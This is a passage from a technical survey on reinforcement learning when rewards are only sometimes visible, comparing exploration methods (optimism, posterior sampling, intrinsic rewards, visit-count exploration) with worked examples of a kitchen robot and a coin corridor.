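Both rules are shortcuts for a calculation that Schulze and Evans set out in full. They add the agent's beliefs to the state, which turns the task into a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. Looking moves the agent to a new state with different beliefs about rewards. After ⊥, those beliefs stay the same, though the agent still learns from the next state. The agent can calculate the probability of each result from its beliefs, so the enlarged problem has no unknowns, and looking has a value like any other action.

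For example, suppose the robot has two pans left. Rinsing always earns 0.5, and scrubbing earns the same reward on both pans, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If the robot never looks, it expects 0.5 per pan, or 1 in total. If it scrubs the first pan and looks, at a query cost of 0.1, it expects 0.4 from that pan. It then scrubs the second pan for 1 if scrubbing works, or rinses it for 0.5 if not, which averages 0.75. The total is 1.15, so the robot should look, as it should at any query cost below 0.25.

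With more pans and more uncertain rewards, the number of possible beliefs grows too large for exact calculation. Schulze and Evans therefore use tree search. The program draws a world from the agent's beliefs and simulates a series of actions in it. It mostly chooses actions that have done well so far, but sometimes tests ones it has rarely used. When it reaches an unexplored point, it finishes the simulation with a simpler policy, then credits the total reward to each action along the way. After many simulations, it recommends the action with the highest average. Given unlimited simulations, this method finds the best plan.

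With a realistic number of simulations, an agent using the standard search hardly ever looks at its reward because, as with two arms, the simulations make no use of what a look reveals. The problem sustains itself, since the policy that finishes the simulations learns only from real looks, and the agent makes hardly any. In *BAMCP++*, that policy also learns from simulated looks. The search also runs several simulations from a new point before it compares the actions there, so that a few unlucky runs don't rule out a look. Even this search does poorly when time is short, because a look is then worthwhile only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards. In a two-armed bandit with 15 rounds, it still wrongly rated not looking above looking after 100,000 simulations.

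BAMCP++ learned where to query the reward. In a Late Fork with three states and a query cost of 0.5, its probability of querying was zero at the unavoidable actions and positive at the fork. With more than 17 episodes, its return was close to the maximum.

Schulze and Evans then compared it with two Q-learners, one that observed the reward on the first N visits and one that used the mind-changing cost heuristic. They tested all three on 25 random worlds, each with five states and three actions, and on forks of two lengths. The table gives the average total return for the random worlds and the longer forks.

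| Task | Maximum | BAMCP++ | First N visits | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | varies | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 30 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The tree search led in every fork with 30 episodes and lost to the first-N rule in every fork with 50. The longest task takes 250 steps, but the search had the same 200,000 simulations as in the shorter ones. The first-N rule wastes a limited number of looks, and that waste matters less as the task gets longer. The rule also benefited because all rewards were 0 or 1. The variance of such rewards is never large, so one N suited them all. In the random worlds, BAMCP++ started with beliefs that matched the distribution from which the researchers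 had drawn the worlds, an advantage a household robot would not have.

### Choosing which recorded moves to grade

When an agent learns from a fixed record of past moves, it doesn't have to reach a state to see its reward, so the only decision is which rewards to reveal. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *Which Rewards Matter?*, where a person can supply the rewards for at most B states. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 states out of 50, too many to try. Adding one state at a time, always the one that most improves the resulting policy, takes at most 500 trials and often comes close to the best selection. But each trial requires measuring how well a policy actually performs.

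The best selections of rewards to observe include some that keep the agent on an optimal path and others that help it return to one after a mistake. A robot that looked only at dishes it expected to handle well would miss the rewards that help it recover.

Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. One part of the limit depends only on the recorded moves, and the other is the uncertainty about rewards, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state. Since the optimal policy is unknown, their method labels rewards that are uncertain and lie on the way to states that currently seem valuable. In a variety of tasks, it performed nearly as well with few rewards as learning with full feedback did.

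The long-Y shows a weakness in this criterion. The optimal policy passes through the whole corridor in every episode, so uncertainty there raises the limit, even though no reward in the corridor can change the agent's choice. The limit is still correct, but an agent that tries to lower it may pay to see rewards that have no value of information.

### Paying to see the state instead

Bellinger and colleagues' agent pays to observe its state rather than its reward. It learns to predict the next state and gradually comes to rely on its predictions. In a grid world called Frozen Lake, it took an average of 18.5 steps per episode and measured the state 10.5 times. An ordinary Q-learner, which measured at every step, needed only 14.0 steps, so the agent's longer route offset some of the saving in measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) treats paid measurement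 as a special case of a model in which the agent's actions determine whether it sees the state.

A robot that misses a reward still knows which dish it is holding, so its next move can be as good as before, but a robot that misses the state may pick the wrong action and then credit the reward to the wrong dish. Once the robot knows the average reward for scrubbing a pan, it never has to see that reward again. If its floor is slippery, though, it may have to keep checking where it is for as long as it works.

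## Why optimistic exploration never switches on the light

In ordinary tasks, the standard way to choose what to try next is *optimism*. The agent assigns each action the highest value its evidence still allows, then takes the action with the highest assigned value. The argument for optimism assumes, first, that the agent always takes an action that might be the best. It also assumes that the result either confirms the high estimate, so the agent has found a good action, or lowers it, so the agent moves on. If both assumptions hold, an overestimate can't mislead the agent for long.

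Some optimistic agents start with high values in their Q table. Others add a bonus that shrinks with experience, and still others plan for the most favourable set of rules that fits their observations. All of them rely on the second premise, which fails when the agent doesn't see the result, because observing ⊥ leaves a high estimate of the reward unchanged.

### A corridor with a button

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling illustrate the failure with a corridor that has a coin at each end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corridor has five cells and the agent starts in cell 2. The coin in cell 1 is worth 0.1 and the coin in cell 5 is worth 1. Taking either coin ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. In its starting cell, the agent can press a button, which takes one step, carries a penalty of 0.2 and makes rewards visible for the rest of the episode. If it takes a coin without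 pressing the button, it still earns the reward but sees ⊥. The agent knows the layout and the button's penalty, and it believes both coins are worth 1.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.1 |
| Go right | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Press, then go left | −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.70 | −0.11 |

The agent goes left, earns 0.1 and sees ⊥. It still believes that the small coin is worth 1, so it goes left again in every later episode. Each time, it earns 0.71 less than it could have.

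If rewards were always visible, this would happen only once. The agent would see 0.1, lower its estimate for going left to 0.1, and go right from then on. A single press would have had the same effect. In that episode the agent would have lost 0.11 points, but over 100 episodes it would have earned about 80 points instead of 10.

One press is enough here only because the agent's other belief happens to be true. If the coin in cell 5 were worth 0.05, the agent would walk past the better coin in every later episode, because it would still expect 0.81 and have no reason to press.

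A reward model doesn't help at this stage. If its estimate for the small coin starts at 1, it stays at 1 after every visit where the reward is unseen. Skipping the update has the same result. Counting ⊥ as zero lowers the estimates for both coins, so the agent then has no reason to walk to either.

The example also depends on the agent knowing the penalty for pressing the button. An agent that was as optimistic about the button as about the coins might press it once to learn the penalty, and might see a coin's reward as a result. After that it would have no reason to press again, even if it had seen the large coin's reward and still overestimated the small coin's.

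### Visible rewards at every other step

The agent's mistake does not depend on sparse rewards. The corridor gives zero reward except at the coins, but the agent makes the same mistake when Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling replace the zeros with visible penalties that grow with the distance from the large coin.

Suppose each step that ends in an empty cell loses 0.05 points per cell of distance from cell 5. Going right immediately passes through cells 3 and 4, which subtract 0.10 and 0.05, so its value is −0.10 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.665. Pressing first adds a step in cell 2, so its value is −0.15 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.55. Going left still seems worth 1, because it ends the episode before any penalty applies.

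The visible rewards have increased the agent's estimated advantage of going left over going right from 0.19 to 0.335, although going right is still the best policy.

### Why looking never seems best

A robot that already knows every reward should leave the light off if switching it on carries a penalty and doesn't affect the work. An optimistic agent leaves it off too, because it picks the most favourable world that fits its evidence and acts as though it already knew that world was the real one, with nothing left to learn.

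In the corridor, if the best plan is worth v, pressing first is worth at most −0.2 + 0.9v, which is lower than v for every positive v. Less extreme optimism therefore wouldn't make the agent press first, and neither would removing the 0.2 penalty, since the lost step would still reduce the value to 0.9v. The same problem arises with queries in a bandit, which is why Krueger and colleagues conclude that optimism can't tell an agent when to query.

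Bonuses that shrink with the number of visits are a partial exception. The bonus for a neglected action can slowly grow until the agent takes it, even if the action is pressing a button. But such a bonus usually depends on how often the agent has taken an action, not on how often it has seen the reward. If the bonus is proportional to 1/√N after N visits, a hundred visits cut it to a tenth whether the light is on or off. After a hundred visits in the dark, the agent therefore treats the small coin as thoroughly explored without ever having seen its reward.

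Optimism can go wrong even when the agent sees every reward it earns. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, note that partial monitoring was already a well-known failure of optimism, and then show a similar failure in a *linear bandit*. Each option in such a bandit is a point, and its average reward is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. The agent doesn't know the weights. One version of their example has these three options:

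| Option | Coordinates | Average reward if the weights are 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

C would be better than A if the second weight were more than half the first. Playing B measures the second weight directly, so the agent can tell whether C is better after a modest number of plays, each of which loses 1 point. Without B, the agent has to detect a difference of 0.01 between A and C when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. By Lattimore and Szepesvári's formulas, the lowest possible loss over n rounds is about 8 log n with B available and 200 log n without it.

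An optimistic agent soon learns that B is poor and stops playing it. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, with options arranged this way, its long-run loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by any factor. They add that the flaw is hard to notice in worst-case analysis, where optimistic methods come close to the best possible result. The agent's loss still grows only as log n, because it learns something from every play. In the corridor, the agent learns nothing from the action it chooses, so its loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

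### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called *Thompson sampling*, plans for a randomly drawn world instead of the most favourable one. Suppose the agent in the corridor thinks that each coin is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1. It goes right only if it draws a world in which the left coin is worth 0.1 and the right coin is worth 1, which happens in a quarter of the episodes. Otherwise it goes left. It earns about 0.28 on average, which is better than the optimistic agent's 0.1, but it never improves because pressing is not the best plan in any of the four possible worlds.

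*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) gives an even simpler case. An email filter can label each message as spam or not spam, or lose c points to see the true label. A wrong label loses 1 point and a right one loses nothing, but the filter gets no feedback from labeling. It starts out believing that either all the messages are spam or none are, with equal probability. For each message, posterior sampling draws one of these two worlds and applies the label that is right in it. The filter learns nothing, so its beliefs stay at 50:50 and it gets about half the messages wrong. With 1,000 messages and c = 0.1, it loses about 500 points, whereas checking one true label at the start would have limited the loss to 0.1.

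The result depends on the filter's beliefs. If half the messages were spam in random order, either label would lose 0.5 points per message on average, and the revealing action, which loses 0.1, would be best. A filter that gave such a world some probability would sometimes draw it, take the revealing action, and learn. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) uses the same game, called "costly matching pennies", to motivate an algorithm that moves probability from the two guesses to the revealing action. When that action loses c = 1/4, an undecided player loses less by taking it than by guessing, and also learns more. *Analysis and Design of Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2020) presents a version of posterior sampling for partial monitoring, with a numerical method for drawing samples from the complicated beliefs involved.

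In the dark kitchen, a robot using posterior sampling won't switch on the light even if its beliefs are wider. The filter pays for an answer instead of guessing, but the robot has to wash the dish whether or not it looks. Switching on the light therefore lowers its total reward in every world it could sample.

### Rewarding information

An agent will choose to look if it values information directly. Suppose the corridor agent thinks each coin is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, plans with the average, and adds a bonus of 0.3 for each coin whose value it learns. Going left without pressing is worth 0.55. Pressing and then going left is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.55 + 0.3) = 0.565, so the agent presses and sees that the small coin is worth 0.1. In the next episode, going right is worth about 0.45 without pressing and 0.42 with it, so the agent goes right and never presses again. The bonus for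 a coin disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn about it, which removes the incentive to turn on the light.

A bonus of 0.25 would be too small, because pressing first would then be worth only 0.52 and the agent would never press. A bonus for learning any reward also makes the agent give up reward to learn about rewards that no policy can avoid.

A better measure is how much an observation reveals about which action is best. Lattimore and Szepesvári's analysis of partial monitoring starts from a theorem by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy that uses this measure. Suppose the agent's expected loss in every round is at most √(βI), where I is the information it expects to gain about which of k actions is best and β is a constant. Then its total expected loss over n rounds is at most √(nβ log k). The bound holds because the agent can gain at most log k of this information in total,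 so it can't keep losing much per round while meeting the condition. Posterior sampling breaks the condition in the spam game, where it loses half a point per message and gains no information, so no value of β is large enough.

*Information-directed sampling* accounts for this trade-off by choosing actions based on the ratio of the squared expected loss to the information gained. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tested it on the three-option example alongside the paper's own algorithms, which use a simpler approximation to that ratio. The paper's algorithms did much better than both a standard optimistic method and posterior sampling, and the best of them was comparable to information-directed sampling.

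In a linear bandit, this ratio is easy to approximate because a single formula links all the rewards. In a multi-step task, the agent must track its beliefs about the whole environment, and Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling object that doing this exactly can be intractable even for small problems.

### Intrinsic rewards

Intrinsic rewards are a less demanding substitute, but many of them reward something other than information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies which behaviour various intrinsic rewards favour when an agent maximises them exactly. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then stays dark. If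 it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours. The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display, so it can learn nothing from watching it. It can hear the alarm in both cases.

| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | Best choice at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Rare observations | Play, if scoring lasts at least 64 steps |
| Prediction error | Observations that are hard to predict | Play, at any discount factor below 1 |
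| Empowerment | Influence over later observations | Play, at any discount factor below 1 |
| Information gain | Changes in beliefs about the alarm | Inspect, at any discount factor below 1 |

Like inspection, switching on the kitchen light is dull but reveals what the agent needs to know. A robot with a bonus for surprising observations might watch soap bubbles instead.

Even information gain can give the agent no reason to inspect. Without discounting, and over an endless future, all policies gain the same expected two bits about the alarm, because an agent that waits will eventually hear any alarm that rings. The agent's choice also depends on how a change in belief is measured. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or only three of them one at a time. An agent that maximises information gain learns all four. An agent that maximises either of two other measures,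 which add up how far its beliefs move at each step, learns only three, because several small movements can add up to more than one large one.

These results show what each reward favours when it is the agent's only goal. In practice, designers add the bonus to the environment reward, which makes its size a further problem. One of the agents that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested receives a bonus of 0.01/√N for its Nth visit to a combination of state and action. In the corridor, when the agent believes both coins are worth 1, pressing is worth 0.3 less than going left. Even receiving the largest bonus, 0.01, at every step forever would be worth only 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so the agent would not press. A much larger bonus would make it press, but could also keep it exploring long after it had learned enough. The bonus also shrinks with each visit, so the values the agent is trying to learn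 keep changing.

### Random actions

Random actions don't depend on the agent's estimates, so they will eventually include one that reveals the reward. In the corridor, random exploration solves the problem quickly. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and three actions presses the button at random in one episode out of 30 on average. It will then most likely go left and see that the small coin is worth 0.1.

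Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that it also works in partial monitoring if the agent's actions together reveal enough to compare all the options. They fix posterior sampling by making the agent pick a completely random action in a small fraction of the n rounds. If that fraction falls in proportion to n^(−1/3), the total loss grows no faster than n^(2/3), the best possible rate for problems as hard as a bandit with a query cost. Ignoring constants, the agent would take about 10,000 random actions in a million rounds.

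Random exploration is much slower when the agent must take several steps to see its reward. Suppose the button is three cells away from the agent's usual route, and at each step the agent has a 1 in 30 chance of taking the necessary action by accident. It needs three moves and then a press, so it succeeds about once in 810,000 attempts. If ε, the probability of a random action, falls to zero before the agent succeeds, it may never see the reward.

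Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling observed this in *River Swim*, a row of six cells with a current that pushes the agent away from the large reward. The button is at the opposite end from that reward. They trained agents with several kinds of exploration, including ε-greedy with and without bonuses. Randomness started at 100% and fell steadily to zero, and monitoring was already on at the start of about half the episodes. After 40,000 steps, the agents had still neglected most combinations of cell and move with monitoring on, and had never tried some. As randomness faded, the agents increasingly relied on inaccurate value estimates to choose where to go, so the researchers' remedy uses visit counts to direct exploration.

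## Exploring by visit counts instead of expected value

An agent that explores by estimated value can avoid the button in the corridor indefinitely, because only pressing it would correct the estimates. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling solve this by exploring without the estimates. Their method, *Directed Exploration-Exploitation*, counts how often the agent has taken each joint action in each joint state and sends it to the combination it has tried least.

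### The decision at each step

Call a joint state s and a joint action a a *pair*, and let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent has tried it. At step t, the agent does three things:

1. It finds the pair with the lowest count and makes that pair its *goal*. If several pairs tie, it takes the one that comes first in a fixed order.
2. It divides log t by the goal's count.
3. If the result is above a threshold β̄, or if the count is still zero, the agent explores by taking an action that leads towards the goal. Otherwise it exploits by taking the action with the highest Q value.

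Suppose the robot in the dark kitchen has washed a thousand dishes without ever turning on the light. Every state-action pair with the light on has a count of zero, so the robot picks one of those as its goal, such as scrubbing a pan in the light, and presses the switch to get there. It would do the same if the light carried a penalty of 20 points instead of 0.2, because it ignores rewards when choosing a goal.

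The threshold determines how many visits are enough. With β̄ = 1, the robot explores at step 1,000 if some pair has fewer than 7 visits, and at step 1,000,000 if some pair has fewer than 14. The required number of visits only doubles while the number of steps grows a thousandfold, so the robot spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

Breaking ties in a fixed order keeps the agent's goal the same until the agent reaches it, since the other counts can only rise. If the agent chose at random among tied pairs at every step, it could keep reversing direction between two untried pairs at opposite ends of a corridor.

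### Finding the way with successor functions

To reach its goal, the agent needs directions that don't depend on rewards. It gets them from a *successor function*, which estimates how often the agent will visit a given pair from now on, with later visits discounted. There is one such function for each pair g that could become a goal, and the agent can learn it with the Q-learning formula:

S_g(s, a) ← (1 − α) S_g(s, a) + α [ 1_g(s, a) + γ max S_g(s′, a′) ]

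The term 1_g(s, a) replaces the reward. It is 1 if the agent has just tried the pair g and 0 otherwise. The agent always knows which state it was in and what it did, so it can compute this value whatever the monitor shows. The robot therefore learns as much about getting around from a step in the dark as from a step in the light. The agent can also use each step to update the successor functions of all pairs, including those it isn't currently trying to reach.

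If moves never fail, an action that puts the agent d steps from its goal has a value proportional to γ^d, so the shortest route has the highest value. When moves can fail, the agent may prefer a risky route that is much slower on average. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 or 100 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the safe route has a discounted value of 0.35 and the risky one 0.45, because a visit 100 steps away has almost no value. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the agent would choose the safe route.

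Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling start all successor values at 1, which is optimistic for state-action pairs the agent doesn't know how to reach. This optimism works because the agent sees the result of every attempt to reach a pair. The agent also takes random actions with probability ε, because its early estimates of how to reach a pair are poor.

### Why exploration fades but never ends

The method should lead the agent to try each of the n state-action pairs infinitely often, so that its estimates become correct, while it spends almost all its time acting on those estimates. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling prove this by counting the agent's trips to goals, assuming that it can reach any goal from any state in at most D steps on average.

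1. The agent sets out for a pair only if the pair's count is below (log t)/β̄. Every completed trip raises the count by 1. By step t, the agent has therefore started at most (log t)/β̄ + 1 trips to that pair.

2. Each trip takes at most D steps on average, so the expected number of exploring steps for all n pairs is at most nD[(log t)/β̄ + 1].

3. Dividing by t gives the expected share of steps the agent has spent exploring. Since log t grows far more slowly than t, this share goes to zero.

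4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the share exceeds 1/√t is at most √t times its expected value. This is nD[(log t)/β̄ + 1]/√t, which also goes to zero. A large share of exploration therefore becomes ever less likely.

5. The agent exploits only when every count is at least (log t)/β̄. It keeps returning to exploitation, and log t grows without limit, so every count must do so too.

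For example, with 24 pairs, D = 20 and β̄ = 0.01, the bound on the share of exploration is 66% after a million steps, 8% after ten million and 0.9% after a hundred million.

The bound is proportional to D, so it helps if the agent takes efficient routes to its goals. Random movement would satisfy the proof, but an agent that steps left or right at random takes 380 steps on average to cross a row of 20 cells, while a direct walk takes 19. Some goals may also be impossible to reach. If the robot has dropped its only sensor down the waste disposal, it can't reach any pair in which the sensor is in its gripper. If one of those pairs becomes the goal, the robot keeps trying to reach it forever and never goes back to exploiting what it knows.

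Under the three conditions for learning with a reward model, the agent's estimates converge to the optimal values. The proof doesn't establish how many steps the agent needs before its policy is close to optimal. It also shows only that the share of exploring steps goes to zero, which is slightly weaker than the usual definition of "greedy in the limit" because that definition concerns every late step, not just most of them.

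### Eight environments and five monitors

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested the method in eight small environments. In seven of them, the agent moves around a grid and can end the episode by collecting a coin. A large coin is worth 1, and small coins that might distract the agent are worth 0.1. In the eighth, River Swim, the agent instead earns a small reward each time it moves left in the leftmost cell and a large one each time it successfully moves right in the rightmost cell.

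| Environment | Size | Main difficulty | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 6 × 6 | No rewards on the way to the large coin | 5,000 |
| Loop | 3 × 3 | One-way cells that force a detour | 5,000 |
| Hazard | 4 × 4 | Cells that subtract 10 points, and quicksand where 90% of moves fail | 10,000 |
| One-Way | 3 × 4 | The only route to the large coin crosses cells that subtract 0.1 | 10,000 |
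| Corridor | 20 cells | The large coin is at the far end | 30,000 |
| Two-Room | 2 × 11 | The small and large coins are in different rooms | 5,000 |
| Two-Room | 3 × 5 | Quicksand can trap the agent on its way between rooms | 10,000 |
| River Swim | 6 cells | A current pushes the agent away from the large reward | 20,000 |

Each environment had one version with all rewards visible and five with a monitor, for a total of 48 tasks. The researchers allowed more training steps for most monitors.

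| Monitor | When the agent sees its reward | Monitor reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Always if the reward is zero, otherwise half the time | 0 | × 1 |
| Ask | When it asks | −0.2 per request | × 3 |
| Button | While monitoring is on | −0.2 per step, and −2 for ending an episode with monitoring on | × 2 |
| Many experts | When it asks the one expert out of four who is available | −0.2 for asking that expert, 0.001 for asking another | × 10 |
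| Level up | At the top level, which it reaches by a correct sequence of actions | −0.2 for every monitor action except doing nothing | × 20 |

In the level-up monitor, an agent stays at its current level if it does nothing to the monitor, so once it reaches the top level it can keep seeing its rewards without further penalty.

The five competing methods were:

- *optimism*, which starts with high Q values and always takes the best-looking action;
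- *naive* exploration, which is plain ε-greedy;
- an *intrinsic reward* of 0.01/√N for each visit;
- *UCB*, which adds a bonus to the Q values of actions the agent has rarely taken;
- *Q-Counts*, whose bonus also takes account of how often the agent has visited the pairs that lie ahead.

All six methods used Q-learning with a reward model. The researchers ran each method 100 times per task and paused training at 1,000 points to test the greedy policy on its own.

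### What the agents learned

Directed Exploration-Exploitation was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. The other methods learned fairly quickly when all rewards were visible, but often settled on poor policies when the agent had to act to see rewards. Even the random monitor misled the optimistic agent, although that monitor carries no penalty and the agent cannot control it.

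Optimism still worked best when every reward was visible and moves never failed, because an agent that follows visit counts must keep returning to cells where it has already found nothing. In River Swim, where moves often fail, optimism did badly even with all rewards visible. The new method did no worse than any other method there, but it had no significant advantage over them.

The random monitor never hides a reward of zero, which biases the average of the rewards the agent sees. Better exploration cannot correct this bias either. In River Swim, moving right in the last cell earns 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 0.6, but the rewards the agent sees average 0.43.

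The number of rewards the agents saw explains much of the difference between the methods. In the Empty grid with the ask monitor, the directed agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, because half of all pairs include a request. With four experts, it saw about 12,500 in 50,000 steps, or one in four. The other methods saw far fewer rewards whenever seeing them carried a penalty. In one run of River Swim with the button, the directed agent visited each pair between 374 and 3,425 times, while the visit counts for each of the other methods had a much wider range.

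These tests provide little evidence about the switch from exploration to exploitation, because the directed agent never switched. The threshold was 0.01, so at step 40,000 the agent would have needed about 1,060 visits to every pair. In that River Swim run, it had visited the least-visited pair only 374 times. The Empty grid with the ask monitor has 360 pairs, and even if the agent had visited them all equally often, it would not have met the threshold until about step 470,000. The good results therefore come from policies that the researchers tested separately while the agent was still exploring.

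This also means that the reported returns leave out the points the agent lost during training. In the Empty grid, 7,500 requests subtract 1,500 points. An agent that walked straight to the large coin in every episode, taking 11 steps, would earn only about 1,360 points in the same 15,000 steps. This may not matter to a designer who can train a robot in simulation, but a household robot that learned this way would ask its owner for thousands of grades it didn't need.

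### The waste in even coverage

The Empty grid has 36 cells and five moves, so it has 180 environment rewards to learn. These rewards never vary, so 180 well-chosen requests would reveal them all, for a total penalty of 36 points. The directed agent made about 40 times as many requests because it counts joint pairs, not the rewards it has seen.

Kazemipour and colleagues' main criticism is that the agent spreads its effort evenly over the whole joint space, whether or not a pair helps it earn more. Suppose a task has 100 environment pairs and four experts, only one of whom is available at a time. The monitor has four states and five actions (asking one of the experts or nobody), which makes 20 monitor pairs. The agent therefore has 2,000 joint pairs to visit but only 100 environment rewards to learn. If it visits each joint pair once, it sees every reward four times, when it asks the available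 expert, and sees ⊥ on the other 1,600 visits. If the rewards are fixed, one suitable visit per environment pair is enough, and the other 1,900 visits add nothing to the reward model.

Those visits may still teach the agent something else, and Q-learning's guarantee depends on them. The environment can affect the next monitor state, so an agent that knows nothing about the monitor might have to try all 2,000 combinations to learn how the monitor state changes. But the environment's state and action don't directly affect whether a reward is visible, so the agent could learn how to see rewards from 20 monitor pairs and apply that to all 100 environment pairs.

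Kazemipour and colleagues found that the directed agent did worse when they replaced the ask monitor with several experts, which enlarges the joint space without adding any environment rewards. Their own method, which builds a model of the environment and the monitor, did better on 43 of the 48 tasks and about equally well on the other five.

An agent that explores by visit count also disregards danger. In the Hazard grid, every action in a toxic cell subtracts 10 points, yet the agent must keep returning to that cell until its count catches up with the others. For the same reason, a robot that had learned that a certain treatment breaks glasses would keep breaking them. The agent also needs a lot of storage to navigate. With 2,000 pairs, it needs 2,000 successor functions of 2,000 entries each, or four million numbers.

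Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling suggest that an agent with a model of the monitor could plan which rewards to see, such as those it has seen least often, instead of which pairs to visit. In the example above, it would keep 100 counts instead of 2,000.

### Withholding rewards until exploration ends

In reward-free exploration, the agent receives the reward function only after it has finished exploring, which separates exploring from earning even further. Researchers measure how many episodes the agent needs to find a policy that scores within ε points per episode of the best one. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, with rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows recent results, without constants and most logarithmic factors.

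| Rewards the agent must prepare for | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Any reward function | S²AH³/ε² |
| One from a limited set, revealed after exploration | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
| M reward functions, all known during exploration | SAH³ log M/ε² |

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that no method can improve on the first of these rates if the rules of the environment may change from one step of the episode to the next. They also give the method that achieves the second rate. That rate's extra term, S²AH⁴/ε, is larger than its other term unless ε is below 1/(SH). With 20 states and 50 steps, ε would have to be below 0.001 points per episode, and few designers would ask for that much accuracy. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, remove the extra term for an agent that knows the M reward functions in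 advance.

Preparing for any reward function takes S times as many episodes as preparing for one, where S is the number of states, because the agent has to estimate the probability of every possible next state after each action. Any set of those states might turn out to be the valuable one, whereas with a single reward function the agent only needs to know the average value of the next state.

An agent in a Mon-MDP has a harder task in one respect, because it isn't given the reward function after it explores. The bounds count only the episodes needed to learn how the environment behaves, whereas a monitored agent must also bring about the conditions for seeing each reward. But the agent can look at rewards while it explores, which makes its task easier. Suppose there are 20 states and five actions, and each of the 100 rewards is either 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and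 log M is about 69. This is more than S, so knowing the list of candidates gives the agent no advantage over preparing for any reward function. But each look at a new reward rules out half of the remaining candidates, and 100 looks leave only one, so a robot that can ask for rewards while it explores would do poorly to wait until the end. At 0.2 points per request, the 100 looks would subtract 20 points.

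Reward-free methods also show that coverage needn't be even. Ridel and Cohen's agent earns an artificial reward of 1/(c + N) for visiting a state and action at a given step of the episode, where N is the number of earlier visits and c is a constant. This draws it towards rare combinations, as in Directed Exploration-Exploitation, but because it maximises the sum over an episode, it has no reason to spend all its time on one that is nearly impossible to reach. Suppose even the best policy reaches a certain pair in only one episode out of 1,000. Collecting 100 visits would take about 100,000 episodes, yet a reward of 1 there adds at most 0.001 to the average episode's reward. Ridel and Cohen's proof lets the agent neglect pairs that no policy visits often enough to matter. An agent that always heads for its lowest count would spend most of its exploration on them.

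## Rewards that can never be seen

A robot that explores for long enough can correct a wrong estimate of a reward, provided that some combination of monitor state and monitor action lets it see that reward. Sometimes no combination does. Suppose the lamp in the dark kitchen doesn't reach the corner sink, which is the only place the robot washes copper pots. It can rinse or polish each pot, but even with the light on it will see ⊥ instead of the reward, which still counts toward its total. More exploration won't help, so the robot has to choose between rinsing and polishing based on what it assumes about their rewards.

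### Indistinguishable reward functions

Imagine two kitchens that differ in one respect: polishing a copper pot earns 1 point in one of them and loses 1 in the other. Whatever the robot does, it will see the same states, monitor rewards and grades with the same probabilities in both. Kazemipour and colleagues, who take the definition from Parisi and colleagues, call two Mon-MDPs *indistinguishable* if they differ only in their environment rewards and, under any policy, every record of what the agent does and observes is equally likely in both. (They also require the visible rewards for an action to average out at its true mean. This excludes the owner who grades only dirty pans.)

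A task is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent could never tell apart from the true one. The agent can then act optimally without knowing which of these functions is the true one. If no such policy exists, the task is *unsolvable*. Parisi and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the monitor always returns ⊥, *hopeless*.

| Kitchen | What the robot can never see | Type of task |
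|---|---|---|
| The lamp reaches every sink | Nothing | Solvable |
| After its tenth dish, the robot must hang up a towel in a dark corner | The reward for the towel | Solvable |
| The robot can rinse or polish copper pots in the dark corner | The grades for copper pots | Unsolvable |
| The lamp is broken | Every grade | Hopeless |

The towel doesn't affect which policy is best, because every policy receives the same reward for it at the same time. Kazemipour and colleagues would still count that kitchen as unsolvable, because they call a task solvable only if the agent can distinguish it from every other task. Their definition is easier to check, but it also makes a task unsolvable when what the agent doesn't know cannot affect any decision.

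### The best policy in the worst case

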